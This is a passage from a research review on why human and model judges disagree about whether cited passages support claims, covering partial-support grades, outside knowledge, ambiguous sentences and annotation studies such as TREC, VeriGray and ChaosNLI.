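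Nobody re-judged the 56% of from-scratch pairs on which the NIST judge and GPT-4o agreed. The new judge would have matched both or neither on those pairs, so including them would reduce GPT-4o's lead. If the re-judged sample was typical of the disputed pairs, the lead would fall from 20 percentage points to about 9 across all from-scratch pairs.

GPT-4o's lead also depends on which grades each judge favoured. Someone who answered "partial" to every disputed from-scratch pair, without reading the passages, would have matched GPT-4o on about 55% of them and the NIST judge on about 29%, which is close to the new judge's results. The new judge did not give one fixed answer, which would have produced a kappa of 0 instead of 0.29, so there was probably some real agreement with GPT-4o about particular pairs. But the percentages alone cannot show that GPT-4o read the passages more accurately than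 the NIST judge.

Across the disputed sample, the NIST judges chose "none" for 47% of the pairs, GPT-4o chose "partial" for about half, and the new judge chose "full" for half. GPT-4o was usually more generous than the NIST judges, so a generous new judge would tend to agree with it, while a stricter one might have agreed with NIST. The re-judging undermines the assumption that the first human verdict was correct, but one more person's opinion can't establish that GPT-4o's verdict was correct.

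### Borderline cases

Examples from Thakur and colleagues show how close some of these decisions are. Several concern how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. In one, the claim was that she became less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices as she matured. The passage quoted a source who said she had been inexperienced at the time of a breakup but was now much less naive. The NIST judge chose "none" and GPT-4o chose "partial".

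The passage supports "less naive" almost word for word, but a judge has to infer "more discerning" by assuming that someone less naive chooses partners more carefully. The track's definition reserves "none" for passages that support no part of the sentence, so "partial" seems the better answer. Still, a judge who thought the sentence was mainly about how she chooses partners could reasonably feel that the passage doesn't support its main point.

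In another example, the answer said that some partners had reportedly taken advantage of her naivety. The passage reported that she felt this about one partner, John Mayer. The NIST judge chose "full", GPT-4o chose "partial", and Thakur and colleagues agreed with the NIST judge. A strict reader could object that the answer refers to "some partners" when the passage supports the claim for only one.

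Other disputes were plain mistakes. One passage stated that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, and the answer repeated this, yet the NIST judge chose "none". Thakur and colleagues also found that GPT-4o sometimes chose "partial" when a passage shared the sentence's theme but supported nothing in it. The definitions may have encouraged this, because they describe an unsupportive passage as "completely irrelevant", which leaves no obvious grade for a passage that is on topic but doesn't support the sentence.

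### How much coverage is enough?

Without a middle grade, judges must answer yes or no even when a passage covers only part of a claim. Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025) studied such decisions in *LongRecall*, which tests whether a generated answer covers the facts in a reference answer. The task reverses the usual direction of citation checking, but the judge still decides whether one text contains enough to establish another. The researchers and three models judged 80 pairs from each of two datasets as "match" or "no match". The researchers then examined the pairs on which the human majority and the model majority disagreed.

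People usually accepted partial coverage that the models rejected. For example, one generated answer correctly described where the town of Pittston is but left out Luzerne County, which the reference had mentioned. Another, about professional ethics, covered communicating conflicts of values but not explaining the basis of one's ideals, although the reference required both.

In one of the exceptions, a case about labour law, the reference said that certain workers might be unable to claim compensation for dismissal because of their illegal status. The generated answer said that the relevant act applied only to legal employment. The models accepted this as the same principle, while the people wanted a more explicit statement.

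Ardestani and colleagues conclude that models follow instructions strictly and people are more flexible. Their sample is too small to support a general rule. The kappa between the two majorities was 0.87 on one dataset and 0.85 on the other, which on a two-way scale means that at most about 11 out of 160 pairs were disputed. The researchers were also the annotators.

Whether people or models are stricter seems to depend on the task, the instructions and the particular judges. In the TREC study, when people judged from scratch, GPT-4o was more generous in about 70% of the disputes. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, researchers had instructions to accept a claim only if the sources supported every aspect of it, and in 85% of their disputes with the model, they rejected a claim that it accepted. But when two annotators for *Verifiable by Construction* graded clinical claims as fully, partly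 or not supported, they were more generous than the model in every dispute.

A middle grade could settle some of these disputes. The people and the models probably agreed that the Pittston answer gave the location and omitted the county, but they disagreed about whether that was enough. With three grades, both could have answered "partial" and left that decision to whoever uses the result.

The clinical study suggests that judges can apply the middle grade consistently. When either annotator or the model chose "partial", the other side agreed about 90% of the time, compared with 39% for people and GPT-4o at TREC. But the judges in the clinical study had an easier task, because they compared each claim with an exact quotation instead of a passage of 500 to 1,000 characters. The sample also had a high proportion of partly supported claims, so agreement on "partial" could be lower in an ordinary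 mix of citations.

### What counts as a part?

Some of the confusion comes from differing definitions of "partial." At TREC, partial support means that the passage supports some of the information in the sentence. Hu and colleagues use the term for a passage that lacks some of the facts a reader needs to infer the answer.

These definitions can lead to different verdicts. One of the benchmark's examples claims that Pashto and Dari are the official languages of the politician Mohammad Najibullah's country. To infer this, a reader needs to know that Najibullah was president of Afghanistan and that Pashto and Dari are Afghanistan's official languages. The benchmark's software creates partly supported cases by deleting one fact from chains like this. If only the fact about Najibullah's presidency remains, the passage contains half of the reasoning, but it is hard to name any part of the claim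 that it supports, so a TREC judge might well choose "none".

Even the benchmark's designers often confused "partially supportive" with "irrelevant" when they annotated it. They had to break the answer and the passage into small facts and compare them. They sometimes didn't know enough about the subject, and they tended to rely on shared keywords. They agreed most on fully supported answers, then on irrelevant citations, and less on partial support and contradiction.

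One of the benchmark's example questions is who plays Patrick in the film *10 Things I Hate About You*, and the answer is Heath Ledger. One passage lists Ledger in the cast without naming his character, and the benchmark labels it partial support. Another passage, in the annotators' guidelines, describes Patrick's role in the plot without naming the actor, and the guidelines label it irrelevant. Both passages omit the connection between Patrick and Ledger, so a reader could defend giving them the same grade.

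Models made a different mistake on this benchmark, often labelling partly supported answers as fully supported, apparently because the answer and the passage shared so many words. Without worked examples, GPT-4 did worst on the "partial" category. It scored 0.46 there, compared with 0.77 for full support, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

In other cases, the passage covers the substance of the claim, but it is unclear whether both refer to the same entity. One answer said that the Maryland Transportation Authority funds certain projects, including improvements at the Port of Baltimore. The passage described the same funding but called the body "the Authority" and "the MDTA". Hu and colleagues graded this as partial support because the full name was absent. A judge who recognised the abbreviation might choose "full", so the grade depends on how much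 outside knowledge the judge is allowed to use.

A "partial" grade can therefore mean that the passage covers one of two benefits, makes a conclusion plausible without establishing it, or uses narrower or less explicit wording. It can also hide a contradiction. Suppose two sentences cite the paragraph about George Harrison, which gives the release month of his first solo album as November and doesn't mention sales. One sentence says that the album came out in November 1968 and sold badly, and the other says that it came out in December 1968. Under TREC's definition, both sentences are partly supported because the paragraph backs some of each, even though it contradicts the second on the month.

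Hu and colleagues would call the December sentence contradictory. Liu and colleagues were less consistent, because their definition of partial support included contradicted parts but their annotation form had a separate option for a citation that both supports and refutes a statement. The wording varied even within the TREC study, where the general definition of "partial" covered any part that the passage did not support, while GPT-4o's prompt mentioned only missing parts. Both Harrison sentences would earn 0.5 under the general definition, so an overseer who saw only the score could not tell which one had the date wrong.

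## What makes careful readers disagree about the same passage?

A passage seldom contains everything needed to support a claim, so readers supply the rest. They can disagree about how much they may supply, or supply different things without noticing. In published cases, the missing piece is often a fact about the world, a person's identity, the right reading of an ambiguous sentence, or a step of reasoning. Some claims also change the scope, certainty or tense of what the passage reports, and readers differ over how much change to accept.

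### Outside knowledge

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a news article that reported that Jack Nicklaus had received six green jackets between 1963 and 1986. A model's summary claimed that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. The winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, so a golf fan would accept the claim, perhaps without noticing that it depends on a fact about golf. Someone who doesn't follow the sport would see only that Nicklaus had received six jackets.

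The organisers of the 2005 entailment challenge had trouble treating such facts consistently. *Local Textual Inference* (Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch, 2005) compares two of the organisers' labels. One passage mentioned cows suffering from BSE, "the so-called mad cow disease", and the organisers labelled as true the claim that bovine spongiform encephalopathy is another name for mad cow disease. Another passage quoted Kurt Cobain, the leader of Nirvana, and referred to his "Teen Spirit" coda, but they labelled as false the claim that "Smells Like Teen Spirit" is a song by Nirvana.

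Both pairs require the reader to recognise a short name. Even the BSE pair takes some outside knowledge, because BSE can also stand for the Bombay Stock Exchange or breast self-examination. It is hard to think of a rule about outside knowledge that would produce both labels.

### Who is the passage about?

The annotators and experts who disagreed about "mayer" in the AIS study also disagreed about the claim that John Adams began reading law under James Putnam in 1756. The annotators accepted the claim and the experts rejected it. The sentence in the passage used only the surname, and it came just after the captions of two portraits, one of Abigail Smith Adams and one of John Adams.

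A reader can defend the claim from the text alone, because the next sentence uses "he". A reader who already knows that John Adams was a lawyer doesn't need the pronoun and would probably never consider Abigail. Rashkin and colleagues point out that such background knowledge may help some people work out who a passage is about.

The annotators disagreed with each other about a similar case. The claim was that Ann Veneman had received an award from a college of the University of California, Davis, in 2009. The passage gave the award and the year but called the recipient only "she" and "veneman". Three of the five annotators rejected the claim. They may have been stricter here because this passage never gave the full name, while the passages about Mayer and Adams each included it nearby.

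Rashkin and colleagues found that their instructions had to set expectations about names, such as whether a person's first name and surname must both appear. They also had to consider whether a place name could stand alone if no other well-known place shared it. A rule like that makes verdicts more uniform, but each judge still has to decide which places are well known.

### Sentences with two readings

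Sometimes readers agree about the facts and disagree about what the claim means. One of Ding and colleagues' examples concerns a factory in Zhangzhou, China, which its owners had planned to build in Xiamen. According to the passage, the plan provoked a backlash over pollution in 2007, and the local government then moved the factory somewhere more remote. The claim, from a model's summary, was that the plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007".

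In the claim, "in 2007" can naturally be read as the date of either the protests or the relocation. The passage supports the claim only on the first reading, because it gives no date for the relocation. A judge who notices only one reading will have no reason to hesitate.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), which presents a method for checking a model's claims against search results, gives another example. The claim was that the chemical reactions inside a battery slow down as it discharges. The researchers found an article explaining that reactions in a discharging battery's cells help electrons move from one terminal to the other. If the claim is about a battery starting to discharge, the article weakly contradicts it, because the reactions are becoming active. If the claim is about a battery that continues to discharge, the article neither supports nor contradicts it.

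### Arithmetic and chains of inference

Judges will usually agree on the answer to a sum, but they may disagree about whether the passage justifies doing it. Rashkin and colleagues illustrate hard cases with an invented example about the running time of the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy. The passage specifies the theatrical edition only for the first film. To reach 558 minutes, a reader has to know which films belong to the trilogy, add their times, and assume that the other two times are also for theatrical editions. The claim also refers to the "full" running time, which a fan might take to mean the extended editions.

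Everyday inferences can involve just as many steps. MacCartney (2009), in *Natural Language Inference*, discusses a passage in which several airlines in a poll saw their costs grow more than expected, and a claim that some of the companies in the poll reported cost increases. A reader has to treat "several" as "some", airlines as companies, growing costs as cost increases, and seeing an increase as reporting one. The last step is not strictly valid, because an airline could have seen an increase without reporting it. MacCartney still counts the inference as valid because an ordinary person would probably accept it.

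Readers have more opportunities to disagree when it takes more steps of inference to get from the passage to the claim. If 95% of readers would accept each of four steps, and their doubts about each step were independent, only about 81% would accept all four.

### Scope, certainty and tense

A claim can stay close to the wording of a passage and still change what it means. Zaenen and colleagues criticised several pairs of this kind in the 2005 data, all of which the organisers had labelled true:

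| What changes | Passage | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | Green cards are becoming more difficult to obtain | Green cards are now difficult to obtain |
| Plan or action | South Korea won't change its plan to send 3,000 soldiers to Iraq | South Korea continues to send troops |
| Scope | Hippos quite often come into conflict with people | Hippos attack people |
| Certainty | A statement said to be from al Qaida claimed that the group had kidnapped an American in Riyadh | Kidnappers have taken a US citizen working in Riyadh |

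Zaenen and colleagues object that something can become more difficult and still be easy, that a country that plans to send troops may not have sent any yet, and that "conflict" is a more general word than "attack". But they concede that someone who knows a lot about hippos might reasonably assume that a conflict means an attack. So readers who seem to disagree about scope may actually differ in what they know about the subject.

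A passage usually still supports a claim that replaces a specific word with a more general one. If Bill murdered John, then Bill killed John. Negation reverses this. "Bill didn't murder John" doesn't support "Bill didn't kill John", because Bill could have killed him by accident. The effect of adding detail can also depend on where in the sentence it is added. If all companies have to file annual reports, then all large companies have to file them, but it doesn't follow that all companies have to file them with a particular regulator. A judge who only checks whether the passage and the claim use similar words could easily miss these differences.

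Careful researchers have adopted conflicting rules about whether to treat a cited claim as certain. Zaenen and colleagues assume that a passage's author is trustworthy, but they don't assume the same of the people the author cites. Ding and colleagues treat a quotation or citation as reliable if its source is clear, so a summary may state its content as fact. The summary must keep the uncertainty only when the source is anonymous.

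Suppose an article reports that a named minister said exports rose, and the claim being judged is that exports rose. The claim would count as supported under Ding and colleagues' rule but not under Zaenen and colleagues' rule. Two teams, each following one of these rules perfectly, could disagree about every claim of this type.

An author's wording can show whether they endorse a report. Zaenen and colleagues note that "As the press reported, Ames was a successful spy" commits the writer to the view that he was, but "According to the press, Ames was a successful spy" does not. De Marneffe, Manning and Potts found in *Did It Happen?* that context and world knowledge also play a significant role in whether readers believe an event in a text happened. A reader who distrusts al Qaida's statements might therefore judge the passage about Riyadh differently from one who remembers news reports of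 the kidnapping.

### How common is each cause?

Song and colleagues examined the disagreements among three annotators who had checked 50 claims, each against up to ten search results. The annotators marked every claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. They all agreed on 41 claims (82%), and Fleiss' kappa was 0.73. The researchers looked at the other nine and identified four sources of disagreement:

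- An annotator made a mistake, such as misreading a name.
- The annotators interpreted the claim or the evidence differently, for example because the claim used "can" and the evidence "could", or because it was unclear what a word referred to.
- The claim was long and complex, which made it hard to check.
- The evidence supported the claim only indirectly, and someone may have overlooked the connection.

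Nine claims are too few to show how common each source of disagreement is. A misread name differs from the others because the annotator would presumably correct it on a second look, whereas two people could reread "can" and "could" and still disagree.

Ding and colleagues built a much larger sample, VeriGray, which contains 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. They labeled each sentence to separate clear cases from doubtful ones. The summaries came from several models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Newer models have since outperformed all of them.

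In these definitions, *D* is the document, *s* is a sentence in the summary, and *E* is outside knowledge of the world. The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies", ⊭ means "does not logically imply", and ¬*s* means that *s* is false. *E* ∪ *D* is the outside knowledge and the document together.

| Label | Definition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, and *D* contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in *s* | 61% |
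| Implicitly supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, but *s* is not explicitly supported | 13% |
| Contradicting | *D* ⊨ ¬*s* | about 3% |
| Fabricated | *D* ⊭ *s*, *D* ⊭ ¬*s*, and *E* ∪ *D* ⊭ *s* | about 12% |
| Out-dependent | *D* ⊭ *s*, but *E* ∪ *D* ⊨ *s* | about 9% |
| Ambiguous | Different readings of the sentence or document lead to different labels | under 1% |

The few remaining sentences contain no facts to check, such as an offer to provide more information.

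One document reports that Eugene, in the United States, won the right to host the 2021 athletics world championships without a bidding process, as Osaka had for 2007. A summary saying this was not the first time would be implicitly supported, because the document implies it without stating it. The claim about Nicklaus and the Masters is out-dependent. The sentence about the Zhangzhou factory is ambiguous, because it is explicitly supported on one reading and fabricated on the other.

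About 15% of the sentences were unfaithful (contradicting or fabricated), with shares ranging from 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 32% for Qwen3-8B. GPT-5's share was 6%, but it also had one of the highest shares of doubtful sentences (out-dependent or ambiguous), at 16%. A judge who accepted all the doubtful sentences would give GPT-5 a failure rate of about 6%, while a judge who rejected them all would give it about 22%. When a model makes few plain errors, its measured failure rate can depend mainly on how the judge treats doubtful cases.

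Outside knowledge appears to be a much more common problem than double meanings, at least in summaries. But the figures measure how often two annotators, both graduate students in natural language processing, settled on each label, not how often independent judges would disagree. The annotators could also have missed ambiguities, because people often see only one reading of a sentence.

Other causes of disagreement have no label of their own. A claim that identifies someone only by surname would probably be out-dependent if a reader needed outside facts to know who the person was. Ding and colleagues told automatic judges that a claim weaker or less certain than the document could still be supported, but that a stronger or more certain one was fabricated. The 12% of sentences labeled fabricated may therefore include some that only overstate the document.

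The definition of "out-dependent" also groups together claims that an overseer would want to keep apart. In logic, adding information never removes a conclusion that already follows, so any sentence that outside knowledge implies by itself also follows from outside knowledge plus the document. If the summary about Nicklaus had mentioned that Paris is the capital of France, that sentence would be out-dependent like the claim about the Masters, which needs one extra fact to connect it to the document, even though the sentence about Paris has no connection to the document.

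Ding and colleagues also assume that the document and outside knowledge never contradict each other. They need this assumption because, in classical logic, contradictory statements imply every sentence. If a misprint in the Harrison paragraph put his birth in 1948, combining the paragraph with his real birth date would produce a contradiction, and every sentence that the paragraph alone did not imply would count as out-dependent. The definitions therefore do not directly cover sources with factual mistakes, although human annotators would ignore this technicality.

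### FaithBench's "benign" and "questionable" labels

The documents in VeriGray came from FaithBench, an earlier benchmark of summaries by language models. FaithBench also tried to separate out doubtful cases. It labeled an addition "benign" if the document does not support it but world knowledge, common sense or logic does, so that a reader would find it acceptable or even welcome. It labeled a case "questionable" if the "classification may differ depending on whom you ask".

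Ding and colleagues object that these definitions are subjective and hard to apply consistently. Readers vary in what they find acceptable, and an annotator considering the "questionable" label has to guess how other people would answer. Ding and colleagues discarded FaithBench's labels, annotated the summaries again, and published examples of what they considered errors in the original labels.

In one of these examples, a document mentioned the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and the summary called it the 2014 prize. FaithBench's annotators had all marked the sentence as consistent with the document. Ding and colleagues changed the label to out-dependent, because a reader needs outside knowledge to date the 46th year. In another, a document mentioned an explosion at a plant in July 2013, and the summary called it the "last one". Two of the three original annotators had chosen "questionable".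 Ding and colleagues changed this label to out-dependent too, because a reader would have to know whether any explosions had happened since.

The new labels are more informative because they show what is missing. But the examples do not prove that vague definitions caused the original errors. The annotators all agreed about the Booker Prize example, so they may have overlooked the missing year. Ding and colleagues also chose these cases to illustrate their criticism, so the cases do not show how often FaithBench's labels are wrong.

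The new labels can also be disputed. One document described a day of golf with "five hole-in-ones, levelling the record from 2002", two of them by Camilo Villegas. The summary claimed that Villegas had tied the record by scoring two. One of the four original annotators chose "benign" and two chose "questionable", but Ding and colleagues labelled the sentence fabricated because the record was for all five hole-in-ones. They are probably right, but they treated unclear grammar as an ambiguity in the sentence about Zhangzhou and as an error here, and deciding which readings are plausible enough to count is a matter of judgement.

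### The 2005–2006 dispute over ordinary judgement

Researchers had argued about where to draw these lines two decades earlier. Zaenen and colleagues wanted the organisers of the entailment challenge to define which inferences counted. They identified three types that depend on an author's language:

- An entailment follows from what the author asserts. If Tony Hall arrived in Baghdad on Sunday night, he was in Baghdad on Sunday night.
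- A conventional implicature is something that the author's wording takes for granted. Someone who writes "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right" is committed to the view that Bush was right.
- A conversational implicature depends on the assumption that authors tell readers as much as they know. "Some soldiers were killed" suggests that not all of them were, but the author could add that all of them may be dead without contradiction.

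Zaenen and colleagues accepted that some world knowledge was unavoidable and would have let readers use calendars, measurements and stable, widely known facts, such as that Baghdad is in Iraq. But they wanted the organisers to define this knowledge more explicitly. The challenge was supposed to test whether systems understood language, and they argued that a system should not be judged on its knowledge of what goes on in the world.

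Christopher Manning, a computer scientist at Stanford, took the opposite view in 2006. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, say that Manning rejected rules about which inferences a context permits. He wanted annotation tasks to feel natural to untrained people, and systems to model the inferences people make in practice. In the abstract of a talk that year, *Robust Textual Inference*, he described the task as drawing conclusions "as a human would, bringing to bear any necessary common sense knowledge".

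Manning's example was a passage about Romano Prodi meeting George Bush to discuss abolishing farming subsidies in Europe and the US. A system should conclude that the two men had met and that the US had farming subsidies, but not that Bush had abolished Europe's subsidies. Zaenen and colleagues could probably have accepted all of this, since the passage takes the existence of the subsidies for granted. The two sides disagreed more over hard examples, which Zaenen and colleagues wanted to settle with a written definition and Manning wanted to leave to ordinary readers.

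Some evidence suggests that ordinary judgement can work without a precise definition. MacCartney, whose dissertation Manning supervised, writes that the challenge left the scope of world knowledge unspecified, but reports that human judges agreed on 91% to 96% of the pairs. The organisers used equal numbers of true and false pairs, so this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.82 to 0.92. But people may agree on most pairs without having a consistent policy for the rest, as the labels for BSE and "Teen Spirit" suggest.

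Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that the field had never formally settled the dispute but had clearly moved towards Manning's position. For example, the photo-caption dataset of Bowman and colleagues and its later extension to ordinary prose prioritized natural inferences over rigorous guidelines. This makes sense for researchers who want systems to understand text as people do, but it is less helpful to someone checking a citation, who wants to know whether a verdict depends on the passage or on something the judge already knew.

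### Can outside knowledge be separated from the document?

Ding and colleagues separated the document from outside knowledge, returning to the kind of distinction Zaenen and colleagues had wanted. Their definition of outside knowledge excludes knowledge of language, including vocabulary, grammar and how people use sentences in context, so a reader may use all of that and still be relying on the document alone.

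Even the green jacket is hard to classify under this definition. Ding and colleagues treat the link between the jacket and the Masters as a fact about the world. But golf writers regularly use "green jacket" to mean a Masters title, so someone could argue that the link is part of the phrase's meaning, in which case the document alone would support the claim. BSE is hard to classify for the same reason, since what the abbreviation stands for is a fact about both a word and a disease.

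Knowledge of the world is harder to separate from the meaning of a passage when readers use it to interpret a word. In another document from VeriGray, Turkey insisted that a jet had "ignored warnings to leave its airspace". The summary claimed that the warnings were to leave Syrian airspace. Ding and colleagues labelled this ambiguous because it depends on what "its" refers to. Most readers would probably take "its" to mean Turkey's, because countries normally warn aircraft out of their own airspace, and the claim would then contradict the document. FaithBench's annotators had all treated the claim as an unwanted error.

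In 2005, Zaenen and colleagues weren't sure whether knowing that Tuesday follows Monday was knowledge of language or of the world. They called separating the two "in any case artificial", but defended it as a practical way to divide a large problem into manageable parts.

Ding and colleagues required annotators who labelled a sentence out-dependent to search for the missing fact and cite a reliable web page that confirmed it, so anyone who questions the label can see which fact the annotators thought was missing. Judges who disagree about whether to allow that fact can still agree that the claim depends on it. The distinction is hard to make reliably, though. Automatic judges given the definitions mostly mistook out-dependent sentences for supported ones.

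People can make the same mistake because they search only for facts they notice are missing. If both annotators had been golf fans, they might have marked the claim about the Masters as supported without looking anything up.

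## Is the disagreement carelessness or a real difference in reading?

Carelessness and real differences in reading both play a part. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected dozens of ratings for each of 496 sentence pairs, the raters formed two sizeable groups on about a fifth of the pairs, which random slips would not produce. But in a later study, annotators reread the reasons they had given for their own labels at least a month earlier and no longer stood by 11% of them.

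Paying for more time or more judges can correct careless verdicts, but it will not make two careful readers agree if they understand a sentence differently.

### What each explanation predicts

A careless judge has misread a word, lost concentration or clicked the wrong button. Researchers can test for carelessness by changing the conditions and seeing what happens to the disagreement.

| What researchers add | If judges were careless | If judges read differently |
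|---|---|---|
| More judges | Verdicts gather around one answer, with scattered exceptions | Two or more groups persist, in steady proportions |
| More context | Little improvement, and perhaps more slips because there is more to read | Less disagreement, if readers had been filling gaps differently |
| A second look | Judges withdraw their verdicts | Judges stand by their verdicts |

Adding judges can't by itself show whether a disagreement comes from carelessness or a real difference in reading, because many people may make the same mistake. If a third of readers overlook the same "not", the share who misread the passage will stay at about a third however many judges are added.

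### More judges

Designers of entailment datasets usually combined raters' answers by majority vote or average, which makes sense if each pair of sentences has one true answer and raters stray from it at random. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested that assumption. They drew 100 pairs from each of five datasets, with no sentence longer than 20 words, and asked 50 online raters per pair how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first, on a sliding scale from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed erratic raters and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. They also rescaled each person's ratings to make cautious raters comparable with those who favoured the ends of the scale.

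For each pair, they set ten ratings aside and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One model assumed a single bell curve, centred on one answer and wider for harder pairs, while the other could combine several bell curves. Extra curves that captured only noise would have predicted the ten unseen ratings worse than the single curve did, but this rarely happened. On 20% of pairs, a second curve accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. The answer to one such pair depended on whether "swatting" something is necessarily forceful. On most pairs, though, a single curve was enough.

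The 20% is a rough figure. Ratings on a sliding scale can bunch at one end and tail off toward the other, and two bell curves may fit these lopsided ratings better than one even if they don't form two distinct groups.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels per item for a dataset called ChaosNLI. It includes 3,113 pairs of photo captions or ordinary prose on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. To limit carelessness, the researchers set an entry test of five easy items, which about 40% of applicants failed, and later blocked 14% for poor accuracy. One item in ten was a hidden check with a known answer, and accuracy on these checks settled at around 92%. Slips at that rate could not produce an even split on a clear item, although people may slip more often on harder items.

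Two of their examples show why five votes are too few. One passage describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the claim is that she is listening to music. The other describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the claim is that the person is falling to safety with it. The original five annotators voted three to two for entailment on both. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 called the headphones claim neutral, so that disagreement almost disappeared. On the parachute claim, the 100 split 50–50 between entailment and neutral.

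The majority label changed for 25% of the caption pairs and 32% of the prose pairs in the dataset. Nie and colleagues had chosen disputed items, and the changes amount to only about 4% and 5% of the full sets they came from. They also collected new labels for 100 caption pairs on which the original five judges had been unanimous. The new labels for those pairs had an average entropy of 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the disputed ones. Entropy measures spread and is zero when everyone agrees.

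### More context

Raters who see only two short sentences have to imagine the situation, and they may imagine it differently. To test whether this explained the disagreement, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word in each with a related word to make a claim. Some raters compared only the two words, others compared the two sentences, and others read the whole paragraph before judging the claim.

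Raters disagreed more when they had more context. The average variance of their ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. In one example, raters mostly agreed that "boating" might or might not involve "picnicking". After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group leaned towards contradiction and a smaller group stayed near neutral. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people given little context rely on the same default meanings, whereas a paragraph gives them more to draw their own inferences from.

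They acknowledge that longer texts also demand more effort, which could produce more slips. How much the extra bell curves improve the predictions is a better sign of real division, since random slips should not create separate groups. That improvement rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, but barely changed for paragraphs, at 0.22. The paragraphs therefore made the ratings more scattered without clearly dividing the raters any further, as tiredness would. The experiment does not support the hope that context resolves disagreement, but it is weak evidence that context creates real differences.

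### What a split can mean

In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) looked for reasons behind the votes in 450 of the ChaosNLI prose pairs and 60 others that had no majority label. They grouped the ten reasons they identified under uncertain meaning, gaps in the instructions, and annotators' habits. In the first round of their analysis, they found at least one reason for 389 pairs. Uncertain meaning was the only kind of reason for about 63% of these, gaps in the instructions for 18%, and annotators' habits for 14%.

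These diagnoses are two linguists' readings of the texts, and nobody asked the 100 annotators why they voted as they did. The diagnoses get some support from 11 pairs in which the linguists found no reason for disagreement. On those pairs, an average of 84 of the 100 annotators chose the same label, compared with averages of about 58 to 68 in the ten categories.

One habit is to let small additions pass. A passage gave the share of a hospital company's beds that were empty, and the claim repeated the figure but added "said the report". The passage mentioned no report, yet 97 of 100 annotators accepted the claim. When another claim added that windsurfing equipment was available "all year round", only 7 accepted it. A strict judge of citations should reject both, so a claim can contain an unsupported detail even when nearly all annotators accept it.

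Jiang and de Marneffe also point out that similar vote splits can have different causes. In one passage, a speaker calls something absurd and Sir James nods. Of 100 annotators, 63 accepted that Sir James thought it absurd and 35 chose neutral. They may all have thought he probably agreed, and differed only over whether "probably" was enough. In other pairs, each annotator may be certain, but they read the sentence differently. A clearer threshold might settle the first kind of disagreement, but not the second, which would require a clearer sentence.

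### A second look

A large, stable minority may still be wrong. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate mistakes from legitimate differences by asking annotators to assess their own work. Four annotators labelled 500 of the ChaosNLI prose pairs and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label they chose. At least a month later, they read all the anonymized explanations for each pair, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The study counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still endorsed their own explanations.

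The annotators stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations. Of the 878 distinct labels they gave to the 500 pairs, 129 (15%) were errors under this definition. Removing the explanations that their writers no longer endorsed raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, so mistakes accounted for a good part of the disagreement. But the pairs still had an average of 1.5 labels each, down from about 1.8.

Alpha rose to 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators approved. This improvement is weaker evidence about carelessness, because a label that most of the group approves is probably one the group also chose.

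The definition of an error is also debatable. One passage said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the claim was that they could cost as much as $5. An annotator chose contradiction, reasoning that the passage said "5 or 6 cents, not $5", then rejected that reasoning in the second round. Two of the other annotators thought it made sense. The label counts as an error because the annotator who chose it changed their mind, but they may have done so either because they noticed a mistake or because they read a colleague's argument that the passage gives only the lowest price.

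Even so, the second look picked out errors better than extra votes did. Of the 100 labels whose explanations got the fewest approvals from the three other annotators, 47 were errors, compared with 35 of the 100 labels that got the fewest votes from ChaosNLI's annotators.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these annotations to estimate how far departures from the consensus depended on the item, the annotator and the round. The item mattered most, with an effect whose standard deviation was 0.74, compared with 0.30 for the annotator and 0.22 for the round. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a departure, which by their figures means a probability of roughly 35%, against 6% for clear items. The odds that annotators would later reject their own explanations were about a third lower on the ambiguous items. Departures on those items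 were therefore generally not careless mistakes. However, Chew and colleagues derived their measure of ambiguity from the same annotations, which may account for part of this pattern.

### Claims checked against documents

The large dataset closest to citation checking is AmbiFC. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) presented its original form in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*. They turned nearly 11,000 yes-or-no questions from search-engine users into claims, such as "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild". Annotators judged each claim against sections of a Wikipedia article, which averaged about ten sentences each, and were told not to use world knowledge.

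Fleiss' kappa was only 0.36. Annotators split between "supported" and "neutral" on 20,366 sections and between "supported" and "refuted" on 6,248, so they disagreed more often about whether the evidence was sufficient than about whether it supported or refuted the claim. Thorne and colleagues reviewed about 12,500 annotation tasks and found that annotators had broken the guidelines in 3.2%, not counting those where the researchers merely held a different opinion. Guideline violations can therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement, although reviewers may not have noticed every sentence an annotator overlooked.

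The 2021 version of the dataset gave each section one label, which the researchers chose using MACE, a statistical model that estimates how reliable each annotator is and infers the most likely answer. MACE treats a wrong answer as a guess by someone who didn't know the right one, so it assumes that disagreement comes from carelessness. A later version kept the annotators' separate verdicts.

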